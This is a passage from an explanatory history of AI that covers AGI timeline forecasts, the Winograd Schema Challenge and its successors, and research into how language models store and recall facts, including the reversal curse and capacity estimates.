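The forecasts people repeat are also a selection from that list. Muehlhauser, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), checked the original sources and concluded that optimism did peak from 1956 to 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it. He dates Simon's sentence about machines doing "any work that a man can do" to 1960, which would make its deadline 1980, not 1985. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that require flexible movement in rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. This context makes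 the forecast less extreme, but it was still wrong, because Simon was writing about which jobs would be cheaper to leave to people, and he still said that machines would be capable of all of them.

The *Life* quotation that Minsky denied looks less reliable in context. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as nearly ready to explore the moon. He also wrote that other researchers had called Minsky's timetable wishful and asked for fifteen years, though few people repeat that part. Minsky later said that at the time he had agreed with McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser could not find him saying so before 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his view as more cautious than it was. A forecast that wide can't be proved wrong for four hundred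 years, so it would not appear on a list of failed forecasts.

Cautious forecasts that came true get even less attention. In 1963, for example, Claude Shannon, one of the four men behind the Dartmouth proposal, wrote that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated networks of brain cells "within the next decade or two". Most early papers on AI gave no dates, and Muehlhauser thinks the doubters may have had less reason to write about timing than the optimists. Armstrong also noticed that early critics often said AI was impossible, a claim that could not appear on his chart because it gives no year.

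The search narrowed the sample further. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 cleaned-up forecasts and found that 5 came from the earliest AI scientists and 18 from a close group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, so these three sources supply 46 of the 65. MIRI had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and Yudkowsky had been active on one of the mailing lists, so the searchers may have found mainly people they already knew. Only three forecasts in the collection date from between 1971 and 1992, so there is hardly any evidence that anyone was saying "twenty years" in that period. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions by 2018, though these included the answers to large surveys.

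Short forecasts are also more newsworthy. Surveys reduce the bias toward short forecasts because they include people who would never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* reports that surveys give somewhat later median dates than public statements by similar people, with a very rough estimate of the difference at less than a decade.

### What seventy years without AGI warrant

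The fifteen forecasts all failed for the same reason, that nobody had built AGI by 2012, so they are not fifteen separate pieces of evidence that AGI is far off. The failures are evidence about the forecasters, but the number of years that have passed without AGI is what matters for estimating when it will arrive.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for cases like this. Suppose that each year is a trial with the same chance of success, and that nobody knows what the chance is. Laplace's rule begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance of failing again next year is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To find the chance of failing in each of the next *m* years, we multiply:

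(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

All the numbers in between cancel. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

m/(n + m + 1)

Seventy years passed between the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 and 2026 without AGI. If each year counts as one failed trial, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of AGI in the next twenty years at 20/(70 + 20 + 1) = 20/91, or about 22 per cent. In 1976, after twenty years of failure, the same calculation gave 20/41, or about 49 per cent. On this rule, a long run of failures is a good reason to doubt anyone who is confident of AGI within twenty years, but not to dismiss the possibility.

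The figure depends on assumptions that are hard to defend. Before any failures, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and a 95 per cent chance (20/21) within twenty years, which would make Simon's forecast cautious. The result also depends on the starting date. Someone who thinks serious attempts began with Cyc in 1984 counts 42 failures and gets 32 per cent for the next twenty years.

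The rule also gives every year the same weight, though far more people and computers were working on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Suppose, for illustration, that effort doubled every decade, with 1 unit in the first, 2 in the second and so on. Seven decades make 127 units, and the next two would add 128 and 256, or 384. If each unit of effort counts as a trial, instead of each year, Laplace's rule gives a 384/(127 + 384 + 1), or 75 per cent, chance of AGI in those two decades, even though the evidence about AGI is the same.

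In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) kept the basic idea but replaced Laplace's starting assumptions. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. His method lets the user choose the chance of success in the first trial, when the trials began, what counts as a trial, and how quickly failures should lower the estimate. He based his own choices on common sense and the history of other ambitious technologies.

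In the simplest version, if *f* is the chance of success in the first trial, the formula becomes:

m/(n + m + 1/f − 1)

Setting *f* to one half gives Laplace's rule again. Setting it to one in 300 makes the chance of AGI in the first twenty years 20/319, or 6 per cent, which is a more believable starting point than 95 per cent. After seventy years of failure, the chance for the next twenty falls only to 20/389, or 5 per cent. Those failures greatly lower the estimate of someone who expected AGI almost at once, but they barely change the estimate of someone who always thought it would be hard.

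Davidson's central estimate was about an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible assumptions gave 1 to 18 per cent. His introduction to the work, *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021), gives about 20 per cent by 2100, with a range from 5 to 35 per cent. He found that faster growth in the number of researchers, or in the computing they used, made an early date more likely.

A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method on the forum LessWrong, objected that there was never a clear "first trial", so its chance of success is meaningless. This is a fair objection to the choice of 1956. A defender can treat that chance as an estimate of how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it, and the wide range of Davidson's results reflects how uncertain that estimate is. His method also deliberately ignores how close existing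 machines seem to be to AGI, so anyone with good evidence about that in 2021 had reason to choose a figure above or below 8 per cent.

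## 2011 to 2023: learned systems pass the tests of common sense

The best-known test of commonsense knowledge in machines was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, proposed in 2011. Its creators thought a program would need a good store of everyday knowledge to pass. By the end of 2019 a language model was scoring about 90 per cent, although nobody had entered any facts into it by hand.

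### Why counting words was not supposed to work

The name comes from Terry Winograd's original version of the sentences about the demonstrators: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these, almost identical but with different answers. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and the program has to choose between two meanings of the pronoun. A rule such as "choose whatever came last" gets only one sentence in each pair right, so it scores about 50 per cent.

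Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, also tried to rule out answers from word statistics. They rejected a pair in which women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since "pregnant" occurs much more often near "women" than near "pills". In another pair they changed a racing car to a delivery truck, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Their argument for the remaining pairs was roughly this:

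1. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" changes the answer.
2. It is "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of these two words would reveal the change.
3. The sentence doesn't state the knowledge that settles the question, such as why a council might refuse a permit.
4. Therefore a program that does much better than guessing must have such knowledge and be able to use it.

The second step was the weak one. They called their questions "Google-proof", but they were thinking of fairly simple statistics, such as the number of search results for a phrase. They did not consider a program that could learn patterns involving whole sentences from billions of words.

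### The 2016 contest

The only contest, held in July 2016, offered $25,000 for a program that scored at least 90 per cent and came close to human performance. In *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz wrote that a program with the knowledge to win should also be useful for planning, diagnosis and understanding stories.

Good schemas were hard to write, so the first round used 60 pronoun problems taken mostly from books and other published texts. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its leg would disappear, "and it did". People answered more than 90 per cent of the problems correctly.

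Four teams entered six programs. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that the best initial score was 29 out of 60 (48 per cent). After the organisers corrected a punctuation fault in the input, two programs by Quan Liu's team from the University of Science and Technology of China reached 35 (58 per cent). If every problem had offered two choices, random guessing would get at least 35 right about one time in eight. No program qualified for the second round, which would have used actual Winograd schemas.

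According to a press report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Liu's team trained a neural network on thousands of texts to recognise how events are related, such as playing basketball and getting injured. Most of the other entrants used explicit knowledge. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) say that these teams supplied only the facts needed for the published examples, so their programs did no better than chance on new ones. This is a clear case of brittleness, but it isn't evidence about Cyc, because Cycorp did not enter.

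Kocijan and colleagues also describe a reasoning program from 2019 that solved 84 per cent of 285 schema sentences when people translated the sentences into logic and supplied the background facts by hand. It solved fewer than half when another program did the translation. The logic was good enough for most of the schemas, but the main difficulty, as with Cyc, was translating English into logic.

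### How predicting words stores facts

A language model avoids that translation. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second word given the first. To get these probabilities, the network calculates a score for every word in its vocabulary, raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by the sum of the results.

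This invented example uses a vocabulary of three words. The network's task is to continue "Dante was born in", and the next word in the training text is "Florence". The training program then changes the network's weights to make "Florence" more probable next time. The table shows the combined effect of many such changes.

| Next word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
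|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 1 | 24% | 3 | 84% |
| Rome | 2 | 67% | 1 | 11% |
| Paris | 0 | 9% | 0 | 4% |

Nobody has entered an assertion about Dante into the network. The weights that make "Florence" a more likely output also help to predict thousands of other sentences, so learning about one Italian poet may improve or worsen the network's predictions about another. Correcting a fact is therefore much harder than editing a line in Cyc.

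The network can pick up commonsense knowledge in the same way. People rarely write that large objects don't fit into small containers. But when a character in a novel can't close a suitcase, the next sentence is more likely to describe taking something out than putting more in. A network that predicts such sentences well has to reflect the rule. What people write depends on what everyone knows, even though, as Lenat correctly said, encyclopedias leave it out.

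In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le used this kind of prediction on the schemas. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn, giving, for example, "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too large" and the same sentence with "the suitcase is too large". Their program chose whichever version the language model found more probable. It did better than guessing, and later models improved quickly. These are scores on the standard set of 273 schema sentences:

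| Year | Method | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rules applied to web search results | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, a larger language model | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on about 40,000 similar problems | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

People scored 92.1 and 96.5 per cent in two studies. GPT-3's score is especially important because the model was not trained specifically on pronoun puzzles, though its training text may have included some of the published schemas.

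### What the test had failed to measure

Davis and Morgenstern helped create the challenge, and they also helped Kocijan and colleagues write the account of its defeat. The group concluded that they had been wrong to assume that a machine must solve these problems as people do. Programs now chose the right noun, but the group saw little evidence that these programs could use common sense consistently.

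Researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the Winograd Schema Challenge were easy to answer by association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A system can guess that "it" is the roof because people often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that loose scoring, remaining cues of this kind and overlap with the training text had all inflated the results. When they corrected for these, the models' scores fell considerably. Models that chose the right answer often failed to choose the right explanation for it.

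The easy sentences cannot explain most of the success. A score of 90.1 per cent means 246 correct answers out of 273. Even if the model got all 37 easy sentences right, it also got 209 of the other 236 right, or 89 per cent. Overlap with the training text is a more serious problem, because that text could contain the answer to any published question.

Some people had expected this outcome. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Davis in an email that the contest would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without any understanding. At a conference the next year, Craig Boutilier asked the test's creators whether they would really believe a program was intelligent just because it had passed. When a program later passed, the creators did not believe it was intelligent.

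They also explained what would count as better evidence, so it would be unfair to accuse them of simply changing the standard once programs had met it. The rule about objects and containers applies equally to loading a van, following a video and fitting an article into a word limit. They wanted tests that required a program to use such knowledge in several tasks, for example by reading a long document and answering open questions. They could show that passing the schemas did not prove common sense, but not that the models had none.

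### WinoGrande and the search for hidden cues

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, tried to make a larger test without the cues. They paid people on the internet to write 77,000 questions in pairs, then had three others check each one. About 53,000 survived. The team used 6,000 of these to train RoBERTa, a neural network, and removed give-away cues from the rest as follows:

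1. RoBERTa turned each question into a list of numbers.
2. The team trained 64 simple programs, each on a different random selection of 10,000 questions, to guess the answers from those numbers.
3. They removed up to 500 of the questions that at least three-quarters of these programs had guessed correctly.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until they found fewer than 500 such questions to remove.

The filter removed a question in which William could climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak. A program can match the negative word "weak" with the less impressive climber without using any knowledge of climbing. The filter kept a question in which Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" had less time to get ready for school.

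The final set had 12,282 questions. People scored 94 per cent on its test questions, and RoBERTa, trained on about 41,000 other questions, scored 79.1 per cent. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated from the way its score rose with training that, if the model stayed the same, it would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people. By 2021, a larger model also trained on other commonsense tests had reached 91.3 per cent.

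Kocijan and colleagues found flaws in the questions too. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square", so the sentence already gives the answer. More than half of the filtered questions had also lost their twins, the original protection against simple rules.

However, what RoBERTa learned from WinoGrande also helped it on another test. Without training on COPA, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, it scored 84.4 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and people score about 99. A trick that worked only for pronouns would not explain this result, though Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that COPA might have hidden cues of its own.

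*WinoWhat* (2025) lists later WinoGrande scores of 80.2 per cent for the largest Llama 2, 83.7 for Gemma 2 and 87.5 for GPT-4. GPT-4 scored lower than the 2021 leader, but it had seen only a few example questions, while the leader had seen thousands. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers had replaced them with much stronger ones by 2026. WinoGrande can barely measure that improvement, because a program had already scored 91 per cent in 2021 and people score 94. In 2025 and 2026, choosing what a pronoun refers to in a short sentence no longer separated people from machines. A program also passed the Turing test in 2025, which Levesque had wanted to replace because it rewards evasive chat.

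### Questioning a model as if it were a knowledge base

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested stored knowledge more directly than pronoun puzzles do. The researchers took facts from existing collections and turned each into a sentence with one word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model ranked about 21,000 possible words, and its answer counted as correct if it ranked the word from the collection first.

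Their best model was BERT-large, which Google had trained on 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and books. BERT learns by filling in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, rather than only the next word, but the training changes its weights in much the same way. The team compared it with three other methods:

- Always guessing the answers that are most common for that kind of fact, such as the most frequent birthplaces.
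- A program that extracts facts from text. The team gave it sentences known to state the facts, and helped it to match names.
- DrQA, a program that searches Wikipedia for a relevant article and picks an answer from it.

| Source of the facts | Facts tested | BERT-large | Common answers | Extraction | DrQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births and deaths, from Wikipedia | 5,527 | 10.5% | 4.4% | 7.6% | – |
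| 41 kinds of fact, from Wikidata | 34,039 | 32.3% | 22.0% | 33.8% | – |
| Everyday facts, from ConceptNet | 11,458 | 19.2% | 4.8% | – | – |
| Quiz-style questions | 305 | 17.4% | – | – | 37.5% |

BERT-large did about as well as the extraction program, although that program was given the right sentences. BERT-large was right 74.5 per cent of the time on one-to-one facts, such as countries and their capitals, but only 1.4 per cent of the time on dates of birth. A date of birth is hard to guess from other information, while the name "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti" suggests an Italian birthplace. For Conti's birthplace, BERT-large ranked Rome narrowly ahead of the correct answer, Florence. As the team pointed out, a model can do well by associating words without understanding the sentences it learned from.

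The ConceptNet row is the most relevant to Lenat's argument, because it covers everyday facts that volunteers typed in. BERT-large got about a fifth of them exactly right. The true figure is probably higher, because the test counted some sensible answers as wrong. For "Birds have ___" BERT-large ranked "wings" first, but the expected answer was "feathers", and for "A pond is for ___" it chose "swimming" instead of "fish". *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) criticises the method for penalising such answers. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that BERT's scores improved significantly when researchers worded the question about the same fact in several ways.

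Even with generous marking, BERT gave too many wrong answers to be useful as a knowledge base in 2019. The result mattered because BERT had picked up these facts as a side effect of learning to fill in blanks. BERT is now a small, old model, and by 2026 people routinely asked its successors factual questions in ordinary English, though they still had to watch for confident mistakes.

### Sutton's general claim

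A few months earlier, Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who works on machines that learn by trial and error, had argued that such results were part of a long pattern. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claimed that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing had beaten the alternatives "by a large margin". He argued that researchers build in human knowledge because it helps within the few years of a typical project, when available computing hardly changes. But the price of computing keeps falling exponentially, so general methods do better over a longer period. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026) gives his example of chess, in which massive search on special hardware beat programs that relied more on human understanding of the game.

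This would be bad for Cyc because computing power grows much faster than a knowledge base built by hand. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows 1,024-fold in twenty years. Fifty people entering facts at a steady pace have, after twenty years, twenty times as many as they had after one. Lenat and Feigenbaum had dismissed the hope for a bigger neural network, but on tests of common sense that approach turned out to work better than their own plan.

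In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts that Sutton's rule "keeps winning" but asks where it stops working. It has worked for problems that resemble search or learning from examples, and nobody knows how large that group is. He suggests that if present methods reach diminishing returns, the tools that work beyond that point may support a different lesson. The objection is reasonable, because Sutton's claim generalises from past cases. A program can always check whether it won a chess game or predicted the next word of a text, but many other problems don't provide such easy and plentiful feedback.

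Sutton's rule is also consistent with knowledge being important. Language models depend on enormous amounts of knowledge, which they get from billions of words written by people. The models only removed the need for specialists to rewrite that knowledge in logic.

### Lenat and Marcus propose a partnership

Lenat responded shortly before he died, in a 2023 paper with Marcus. They conceded that language models' abilities were often "uncanny" and did not propose replacing the models with Cyc. But they argued that training teaches a model to produce plausible text, which is not always correct, and that the models still lacked important aspects of reasoning. They listed sixteen things a trustworthy AI should have.

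They particularly emphasize long arguments that people can check. In the earlier example of Tom and Anna, every conclusion comes with the assertions behind it, so a reader who doubts that Tom is smiling can find the rule responsible and correct it. Cyc can also record where each assertion came from. A language model may generate a convincing explanation for its answer, but that explanation may not describe how the model produced the answer.

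They therefore wanted to combine the two. A language model would translate English for Cyc, and Cyc would do the strict reasoning and record each step. This reverses the order in the threshold claim, because a network trained without a hand-written knowledge base would do the reading.

The weak point of combining a language model with Cyc is the translation. If the language model mistranslates a question, Cyc may correctly prove the answer to a different one. The schema program that did well only when people translated for it shows how much can depend on this step, although language models translate far better than the software that program used.

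Lenat and Marcus were judging the models of 2023, and those of 2026 were much better at reasoning. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) nevertheless maintains that their criticism still held and that language models remained brittle. It also describes the reception of Cyc outside Cycorp as "lukewarm", possibly because the system was closed. Using Cyc itself to test the proposed partnership would have required the company's cooperation.

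## 2023 to 2026: how far stored facts explain what language models can do

Language models provide a test of the sufficiency claim that Cyc never could, because they hold far more facts than any team has typed in. The models that hold the most facts often aren't the best at reasoning, which is evidence against the view that stored facts matter most.

### How many facts fit in a model

A language model stores what it learns in its parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Nobody can count the facts stored there the way they can count the assertions in Cyc. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models on text about invented people. A program generated between 10,000 and ten million people and chose each person's details at random, so a model could learn them only from the training text.

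They measured the facts in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among *n* of them takes log₂ *n* bits. Describing one invented person, apart from the name, takes about 47.6 bits:

| Detail | Equally likely options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| City of birth | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Subject studied | 100 | 6.64 |
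| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |

The models had between a million and half a billion parameters. They read biographies that gave these details in many different wordings, until each fact had come up 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li then checked what probability *p* a model gave to each correct detail. Roughly, the number of bits it had learned about that detail is:

log₂(number of options) − log₂(1/p)

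A model that has learned nothing about someone's city of birth gives the right city a probability of 1/200, so it has learned none of the 7.64 bits needed to identify the city. At a probability of one half it has learned 7.64 − 1 = 6.64 bits, and at certainty all 7.64. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the bits for everyone, plus a few for the names, and divided by the number of parameters. Models of every size reached at least 2 bits per parameter when the training data described enough people, and none went above 2.3.

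At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough to store six facts about each of roughly 294 million of the invented people (14 billion ÷ 47.6), or nearly 1.8 billion facts. This is about sixty times Cyc's final count of assertions, though a date of birth is much less useful than a general rule.

Lenat thought in 2001 that a typical person knows 100 million things. The same model would have 140 bits for each one. Picking one of the 100,000 or so concepts that Cyc had in 1995 takes about 17 bits, so a simple statement that combines three concepts takes about 50. On these figures, everything a person knows would fit easily in the model, which was small by 2026 standards.

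More boldly, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together. They put the two at no more than about 20.5 billion words, so their estimate works out at under 0.7 bits of knowledge a word. The claim is about a model fourteen times the size of their largest model.

Ordinary training text is less helpful than the biographies used in the study. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about one bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the text was also junk, their capacity for useful facts fell by a further factor of twenty. Labeling the start of each useful passage, much as a web page carries its site's name, reduced that loss to a factor of two. A model may therefore fail to store a fact that appears once on an obscure page, even if it has spare capacity.

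Later estimates differ from two bits per parameter because they measure other things. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels on a series of small networks and got 0.78. A model with 7 billion parameters would hold about 25 billion bits by the first estimate and 5.5 billion by the second, so two bits per parameter is a useful rule of thumb but not a constant.

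Morris and colleagues also found that as they trained a model on more and more ordinary text, it memorised particular passages until it was full, then memorised less of each passage and relied more on general patterns. Similarly, one of Yudkowsky's calculators without room to store every sum would need something like a rule for carrying. Developers train models far beyond the point where they are full. One model that Morris and colleagues mention has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of that amount. Text compresses well, so the real gap is smaller, but the model still could not have stored most of its training text.

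### Facts that work in one direction

A language model can store a sentence without being able to use it. In earlier experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained on only one wording of each biography could recite the biographies but answer almost no questions about them.

More surprisingly, a model that can answer a question about a fact may fail when the question is reversed. If Cyc contains the assertion that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, it can use that one assertion to answer both "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" In 2023 GPT-4 could answer the first question but not the second. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this weakness was general.

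They had GPT-4 invent facts that no model could have seen, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They then trained GPT-3 further on 30 facts with the description first and 30 others with the name first, wording each fact 30 ways without changing the order. Finally, they asked it about each fact in both directions.

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
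|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |

When the researchers asked the reverse question, which called for a name, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Adding other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn to reverse them, did not help, and neither did using more than ten times as many examples.

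The way these models learn explains much of this. Training on "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" makes the name more probable after the description, but nothing in that training pushes the model to make the description more probable after the name. GPT-4 can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt, but doesn't make the same inference from a fact stored in its weights.

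Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named a parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given those parents, it named the child only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence because the web has more text that starts from the celebrity than from the parent, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to be careful about private individuals. However, early Llama models without such training had the same gap.

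The obvious fix for the reversal curse is to train in both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used every passage twice, once with its word order reversed but names left intact, and their models did far better on reversed questions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the internals of models trained in this general way. The models seemed to have stored each fact as two separate entries, one for each direction, with little sign of a single entry that worked both ways. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) report that a different design overcomes the problem without special training text. Their network learns to predict its own internal description of what is missing, rather than the missing words.

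### Facts that a model holds but can't find

By 2026 the leading models rarely failed because a well-documented fact was missing. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They separated storing a fact from recalling it as follows:

1. They gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the word before the answer, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. If it was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as stored.
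2. They took the passage away and asked four questions, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse. The model had to get every one right more than half the time before they counted the fact as known.
3. They repeated the second step, but let the model "think", meaning that it could write out intermediate steps before it answered.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but, without thinking, could not recall 25 to 33 per cent. A single badly handled question counts against a fact, so these figures are not the share of answers that were wrong. The models had the most trouble with rare facts and reverse questions. When the researchers offered four possible answers, however, the models did as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, recognising answers they could not produce.

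These results are much better than the near-zero scores of 2023, but the two tests are not equivalent. Berglund and colleagues made sure the model had seen each fact in only one order, while the web probably mentions the Boardwalk club and Oasis in both orders.

Vaughan Pratt complained that Cyc didn't know what it knew. Language models seem to have a milder form of this problem, and adding facts does not fix it. Among the 13 models, larger ones stored more facts, but size alone did not reliably improve recall. Thinking did, recovering 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. It gave the model more computation to search for what it had already stored, but no new information.

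### Documents that teach facts and documents that teach methods

If language models reasoned mainly by looking up stored answers, the training documents that contributed to a correct piece of reasoning should contain the answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from the text both had learned from. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that needed simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

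The direct way to test whether a document mattered would be to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the answer became less probable. Doing that 5 million times would take too much computation, so Ruis and colleagues used a mathematical approximation to rank the documents for every question.

For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. Answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these questions tended to show how to do that kind of calculation, often in code. A document that helped with one question about the slope of a line usually helped with others that used different numbers, but documents that helped with one fact did not generally help with another.

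This is evidence against the idea that models simply retrieve solutions they have seen, at least for the three easy kinds of mathematics in the study. It counts less against Lenat than it might seem to, because he and Feigenbaum had always counted methods as knowledge, and the models learned these methods from text people had written. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes to build intelligence from separate facts, because a method for calculating any slope can solve more problems than any number of stored slopes.

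A model may not need text about the world to begin learning such methods. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary language, code or mathematics. This first stage improved the models' later learning in several of these areas. The paper compares it to children stacking blocks before they acquire much knowledge.

Other researchers have tried storing facts in a separate part of the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a lookup memory called Engram into a language model, so that the model could fetch some material from a large table rather than work it out again. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) compares a 27-billion-parameter model that has Engram with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. The Engram model did substantially better on RULER, which tests how well a model finds and uses information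 in a long document. It still did better when DeepSeek compared the two at points in training where they predicted text equally well. Perhaps the table took over some routine recall and left more of the network free for other work. But handling long documents is only loosely related to reasoning, so the result is at most a hint that such a table improves reasoning.

Facts can also stay outside the model. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the passages it finds into the prompt. DrQA, which beat BERT on quiz questions in 2019, worked in a similar way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts that the models failed to recall. A small model with a search program can therefore answer many questions that would otherwise need a much larger one. The reversal curse should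 also affect it less, since models can easily reverse a statement that is in the prompt.

Retrieval doesn't remove the need for general knowledge, though. Someone betting on a horse race won't search the obituaries for the jockey's mother unless they already know that grief affects people's work. Similarly, a language model can retrieve a particular fact from an outside store, but it needs enough background knowledge to search for it in the first place.

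### More facts against more reasoning

In February 2025 OpenAI published an unusually clear comparison between a model with many facts and a model with practice in reasoning. GPT-4.5, its largest chat model, answered without first writing out its reasoning. o3-mini was a smaller model trained to write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Companies usually train models to do this by having them attempt problems with checkable answers many times, then adjusting their parameters to make the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

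The figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). GPT-4o is an older model that also answered without thinking.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short questions about little-known facts) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

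GPT-4.5 correctly answered four times as many factual questions as o3-mini but solved fewer than half as many mathematics problems. If the ability to reason followed from the number of stored facts, we would expect GPT-4.5 to have solved more of the mathematics problems too.

The other rows complicate this, because GPT-4.5 had no special training in reasoning but solved about four times as many competition problems as GPT-4o. More text and a larger network had evidently improved more than its memory. GPT-4.5 also easily beat o3-mini on the programming jobs, perhaps because real jobs depend on a lot of incidental knowledge that competition problems leave out. OpenAI changed several things between the models, including their size, so the table can't show how much each change contributed.

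Li's study allows a better comparison because it covers many models over a longer period. Li, who works for Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, from facts that almost every model states correctly to the research fields of rarely cited computer scientists. He dropped 89 ambiguous or wrong questions and put the rest to 93 models whose developers had published their size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to a model's score.

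Li then held size constant to see whether newer models did better. He put his own questions to 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and also used the scores that developers had published on four standard tests.

| Test | Models | Gain per month at the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Li's questions about obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 points |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 30 | 0.58 points |
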